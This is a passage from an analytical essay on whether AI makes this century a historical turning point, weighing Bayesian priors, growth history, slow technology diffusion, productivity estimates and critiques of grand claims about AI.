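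Suppose civilisation will last 10,000 centuries and, before we look at any evidence, each is equally likely to be the most influential. The chance that it is ours is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Evidence changes these odds by a number called the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

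The claim that we live at a hinge of history reaches even odds only if the evidence favours it by about 10,000 to 1. MacAskill estimates that a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance favours its hypothesis by about 3 to 1, a Bayes factor of 3, and notes that researchers regard a factor of 100 as "decisive". The case for a hinge of history rests on informal arguments about future technology, so he doubts that it justifies a factor near 10,000.

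He also calls the claim "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is wildly improbable, yet we believe our eyes when we see it dealt. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at the most important time in history should suspect their own reasoning, because that mistake is easy to make. More than 2,000 years ago the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (He had a point. The dynasty collapsed within about 15 years of unifying China, but imperial rule lasted until 1912.)

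MacAskill (2019) made an earlier version of the argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* If even one ordinary century in a hundred gives its inhabitants seemingly strong evidence that they live at the hinge of history, that evidence can't have a Bayes factor above 100.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, replied in the comments that equal chances are the wrong starting point. Some events, such as extinction or lock-in, can happen only once and prevent similar events later, so early centuries are more likely to contain them than late ones. Under a standard rule due to Laplace, if something has not happened in *n* periods, the chance of it happening in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the coming century is about 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of years.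 About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 under a variant of the rule that he favours.

The choice of starting point matters more than most of the evidence, as the following calculations show.

| Starting chance | Source | Bayes factor needed for even odds | Chance after a factor of 3 | Chance after a factor of 100 |
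|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Equal chances for 10,000 centuries | 9,999 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1,999 | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 40 | Ord's variant, counting lives | 39 | 7% | 72% |
| 1 in 20 | Laplace's rule, counting lives | 19 | 14% | 84% |

MacAskill objected that Ord's answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Counting from the Industrial Revolution, about three centuries ago, gives a chance of 1 in 5. Counting from the first mammals, more than two million centuries ago, gives less than 1 in 2 million. He added that the rule gives silly results for other superlatives. The first person would have had to believe they had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even while expecting billions of successors.

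Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's starting point implies, before anyone has examined any weapons or diseases, that extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century is almost impossible.

Ord has the stronger argument about turning points, since an event that closes off later possibilities would make its period a turning point. But his figure of 5% is no more secure than the choice to count lives from the origin of *Homo sapiens*. The low starting chance is a good reason to demand strong evidence, though it can't show that the evidence is missing.

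### Influence and ignorance

MacAskill's other argument is that influence has grown along with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, and had no idea how long humanity might last. We would rather such a person had invested money for us to spend than tried to improve the far future directly. Money invested at 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill expects our descendants to be more influential than we are, since they will probably know far more.

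This is a serious argument about when to give money away, but it has little bearing on whether AI is a turning point. MacAskill distinguishes influential times from "pivotal" ones. A hunter-gatherer who unknowingly had the chance to shape the entire human future would have lived at a pivotal time, but not an influential one, because they could not have used that chance to do good on purpose. The people building AI could be in the same position. Mogensen (2022) argues in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of influence leaves important ambiguities, and criticises both of his arguments.

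### Signs that this period is unusual

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts that it sounds absurd to claim we live at such a special time, and this made him sceptical for years. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that the alternatives are just as strange.

He draws a timeline of the galaxy from its beginning until beings from Earth have settled it. He thinks AI could make this expansion possible this century. A more conservative person might think it will take 100,000 years, with many civilisations rising and falling first. On a chart covering billions of years, the two dates are less than a pixel apart, and on either view we live at the very start of the galaxy's change from nearly lifeless to largely populated.

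The only way to avoid this conclusion is to believe that the expansion will never happen. Karnofsky lists reasons why it might not, including extinction, aliens and limits on space travel. He gives them a combined probability of more than 50%, but thinks ruling out expansion would take extraordinary confidence in at least one of them.

Karnofsky's timeline is a good reply to the assumption that the present must be typical. It gives much weaker support for singling out this century, because 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries and the timeline doesn't distinguish among them. He concedes that the conservative view lacks the same urgency for our generation.

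In *Most Important Century*, the summary of his series, Karnofsky uses economic growth to argue that this century is special, as well as this era. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his own position. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would end up with 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow long before then, so the present period of fast growth is brief and unusual. People also move through the list of possible inventions, including dangerous ones, most quickly when growth is fast.

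Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within the 10,000 years around the period of fast growth. If that chance is spread evenly over those 100 centuries, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The evidence about AI then has to raise the odds by a factor of about 1,000, instead of 10,000, to make them even.

By 2025 MacAskill had come to think the evidence was much stronger. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned from the details of a technology had made better predictions about COVID, solar power and AI than people who expected broad trends to continue. He also singled out the next five to ten years because AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He had compared the predictions only informally, though, and he acknowledged that forecasters with the best records in prediction contests don't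 share many of his views.

### Earlier jumps in growth

If economic growth has sped up sharply before, it might do so again. In his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three long periods of roughly steady growth, each far faster than the one before.

| Main way of life | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
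|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 144 times |

Another speed-up of the same size would make the economy double every 9 to 16 days. No economy in recorded history has grown nearly that fast, and a period in which such growth began would easily meet the large-effect condition.

Two speed-ups are far too few to support such a forecast. We can't learn from them how much speed-ups usually vary, whether there will be a third, or what would cause it. Estimates of output in the distant past also rest largely on guesses about population. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry comes from a fitted curve, and the world economy has never grown that fast for long. At 3.5% a year, the growth rate MacAskill uses, output doubles in about 20 years. If we put 20 years in the table instead of 6.3, the second speed-up falls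 to about 45 times, and the predicted next doubling time becomes one to five months.

Hanson said only that the pattern weakly suggests a new period of faster growth. But it does show that today's growth rate isn't fixed, since people in either of the earlier periods would have been wrong to expect theirs to continue.

The forecast is more plausible given how quickly AI labour could expand. It takes about 20 years to raise and educate a worker, but a company with enough chips can start another copy of an AI in minutes. If AI could do nearly all kinds of work, including building more chips and power stations, the supply of labour would no longer limit growth as it does now. The next objection concerns whether AI could do all that work.

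### How slowly technology spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on a 2025 paper he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. He distinguishes four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

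He compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clear up several misunderstandings of their position. They compare AI to electricity and say that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving, but argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to shape the result however fast the technology advances. In their view, even an AI that improved its own design would face external obstacles. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century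 technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about deployment, not news about AI's abilities, can test their main claim. They do make some more specific predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

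Slow diffusion is a better objection to forecasts of sudden upheaval than to the idea of a turning point. Farming took thousands of years to spread, yet few people would deny that it changed the long-run future, and an AI transition that took 50 years would be much faster. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* similarly objects that the "normal technology" view seems to allow for systems that could replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, in which case "normal" is the wrong word. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

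Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this possibility. They don't try to predict what comes after the world they describe, just as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted computers. Slow diffusion affects the third condition most. If the effects take decades, people have many opportunities to alter them, and no single decade or company is likely to determine the outcome.

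### Comparing AI with print and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) object to treating large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information gathered by others. A language model condenses an enormous body of text into something people can query and rearrange, much as a price condenses countless facts about supply and demand into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

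If this is right, it undermines the picture of AI as a successor species, but AI could still be important. Farrell and colleagues say that comparing AI with print, markets and bureaucracies suggests a larger potential impact, since all three were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace much of today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, which imagined a "Singularity" after which machines transform the human condition. They argue that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, which makes that the turning point and AI a later stage of the same long process.

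Farrell and Shalizi can reasonably treat AI as a late stage of the Industrial Revolution, but the Industrial Revolution could equally be called a late stage of farming, since it needed large settled populations. The strength of their objection depends on how much later events could still change the future. If the factories of 1800 made today's AI and its consequences nearly inevitable, Farrell and Shalizi have the right date for the turning point. If AI could still lead to very different futures, it could be a turning point too.

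The claim that large models are not agents has held up less well. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that larger models would not turn into agents, and that models are least accurate in rare or entirely new situations. Companies now run language models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has used them to find better answers to some mathematical problems than people had found. These successes make it harder to regard models as only a way of retrieving and rearranging what people already know, though they don't show that a model has desires or a stake in its own survival.

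### Estimating AI's effect on the economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known estimate of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, that employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would save about 14.4% of their cost. The gain in productivity across the economy is the product of the three:

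0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7% over ten years

A gain that small would be hard to notice, and harder to call a turning point. But Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on early experiments with chatbots, in tasks such as business writing and customer support, and today's agents can do much more. If AI instead affected half of all tasks and saved 30% of their cost, the gain would be 15% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year. That would roughly double a rich country's usual productivity growth, though the economy would still grow far more slowly than one that doubles every few months.

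The method also measures savings on existing work. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI would speed up science because he thought large effects of that kind were unlikely within ten years. The case for a turning point depends mostly on this possibility, because faster research could keep raising the rate at which everything else improves, whereas a cheaper way of answering customers saves money only once for each task.

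### Faster research and its limits

Mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence that AI can contribute to research. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record, among methods that also speed up the multiplication of larger tables, was 49 and had stood since Volker Strassen's work in 1969.

This result shows that AI can add to what experts know in at least one subject. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because mathematics has almost none of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A new way of multiplying doesn't need a factory, clinical trial or permit, and a computer can check it quickly. In most other fields, people have to try an idea in the world to find out if it works.

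AI research itself lies somewhere in between. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. The length of the tasks that the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend supports the view that AI will speed up its own development. However, METR used tasks that a program could score automatically, and choosing which experiments are worth running may be harder to delegate to AI.

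Even a large gain on one task can have a modest effect on finished output. A software company that writes code faster still has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and talk to customers.

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 go on writing code and 64 on everything else. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the total falls to

64 + 36/2.8 ≈ 77 hours

and the same staff can make 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the total would be 64 hours and the increase would stop at 56%.

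The calculation illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point, which holds as long as people keep doing the other 64 hours of work. If AI takes over reviewing and testing too, the limit changes. A forecaster can therefore learn more from the slowest remaining steps than from another record on a coding test. The evidence from mathematics and software also covers too short a period to show whether AI's effects will last.

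### The objection to cosmic language

Some critics object less to the forecast than to what people gain by making it. Farrell and Shalizi quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", and say that many of the industry's founders and funders built their businesses around the mythology of the Singularity. A company can ask for more money by promising a turning point in world history than by promising office software. Officials may also act on such language. Farrell and Shalizi think claims about AGI seem to have been one influence on the Trump administration's deep cuts to government agencies.

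These motives affect how much weight the forecast deserves as testimony, but they don't settle whether it is true, since people who profit from a claim are sometimes right. Suppose a company would call its product epoch-making 95% of the time if that were true and 90% of the time if it weren't. Its statement then has a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it barely supports the claim. A proof that anyone can check doesn't depend on the company's honesty in the same way. The discount also applies to people who warn about AI. MacAskill admits that those who want more action against extinction, himself included, may unconsciously exaggerate the danger.

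The other objection is that grand claims distract from present harms. Bacharach, in The New Republic, calls the most extreme claims a distraction and points out that AI "needn't be a devil" to help the Pentagon wage aggressive wars or the immigration authorities track people. Farrell and colleagues likewise say that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from questions such as who will profit from the models and whether they will make culture more uniform.

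Researchers can test whether sweeping claims about AI distract people from its present harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to human survival. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, not how lawmakers divide their time or how foundations award grants. Because that time and money are limited, sweeping claims could still crowd out other work.

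### Which objections depend on evolution

Most of these objections, and much of the case for calling AI a turning point, do not depend on comparing AI with natural selection. The table shows which condition for a turning point each objection challenges.

| Objection | What it challenges | Does it target the comparison with evolution? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one century is unlikely to be the most influential | All three conditions together | No |
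| Technology spreads slowly | A large effect soon, and one that a few people could settle | No |
| AI will add little to productivity | A large effect | No |
| Two jumps in growth are too few to extrapolate | A large effect | No |
| Large models are cultural technologies, not agents | The idea that AI is a new kind of being | Partly: firms' products could still undergo selection |
| Evolution has no direction | The idea that AI is the climax of the history of life | Yes |
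| Cosmic language serves its speakers or distracts from present harms | The trustworthiness and usefulness of the claim | Only when the language is about evolution |

A historian could therefore reject everything Wright says about evolution and still conclude that AI is a turning point, based on research automation and economic growth. Someone else could accept that AI systems will evolve but think their evolution will matter about as much as that of computer viruses has.

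One evolutionary argument counts against calling AI a turning point. If Hanson is right that whatever spreads best eventually dominates under open competition, selection will replace the goals people give AI this century. AI would still have a large effect, but the long-run future would be much the same whatever goals people chose. On that view, only decisions that determine whether competition stays open could make this period a turning point.
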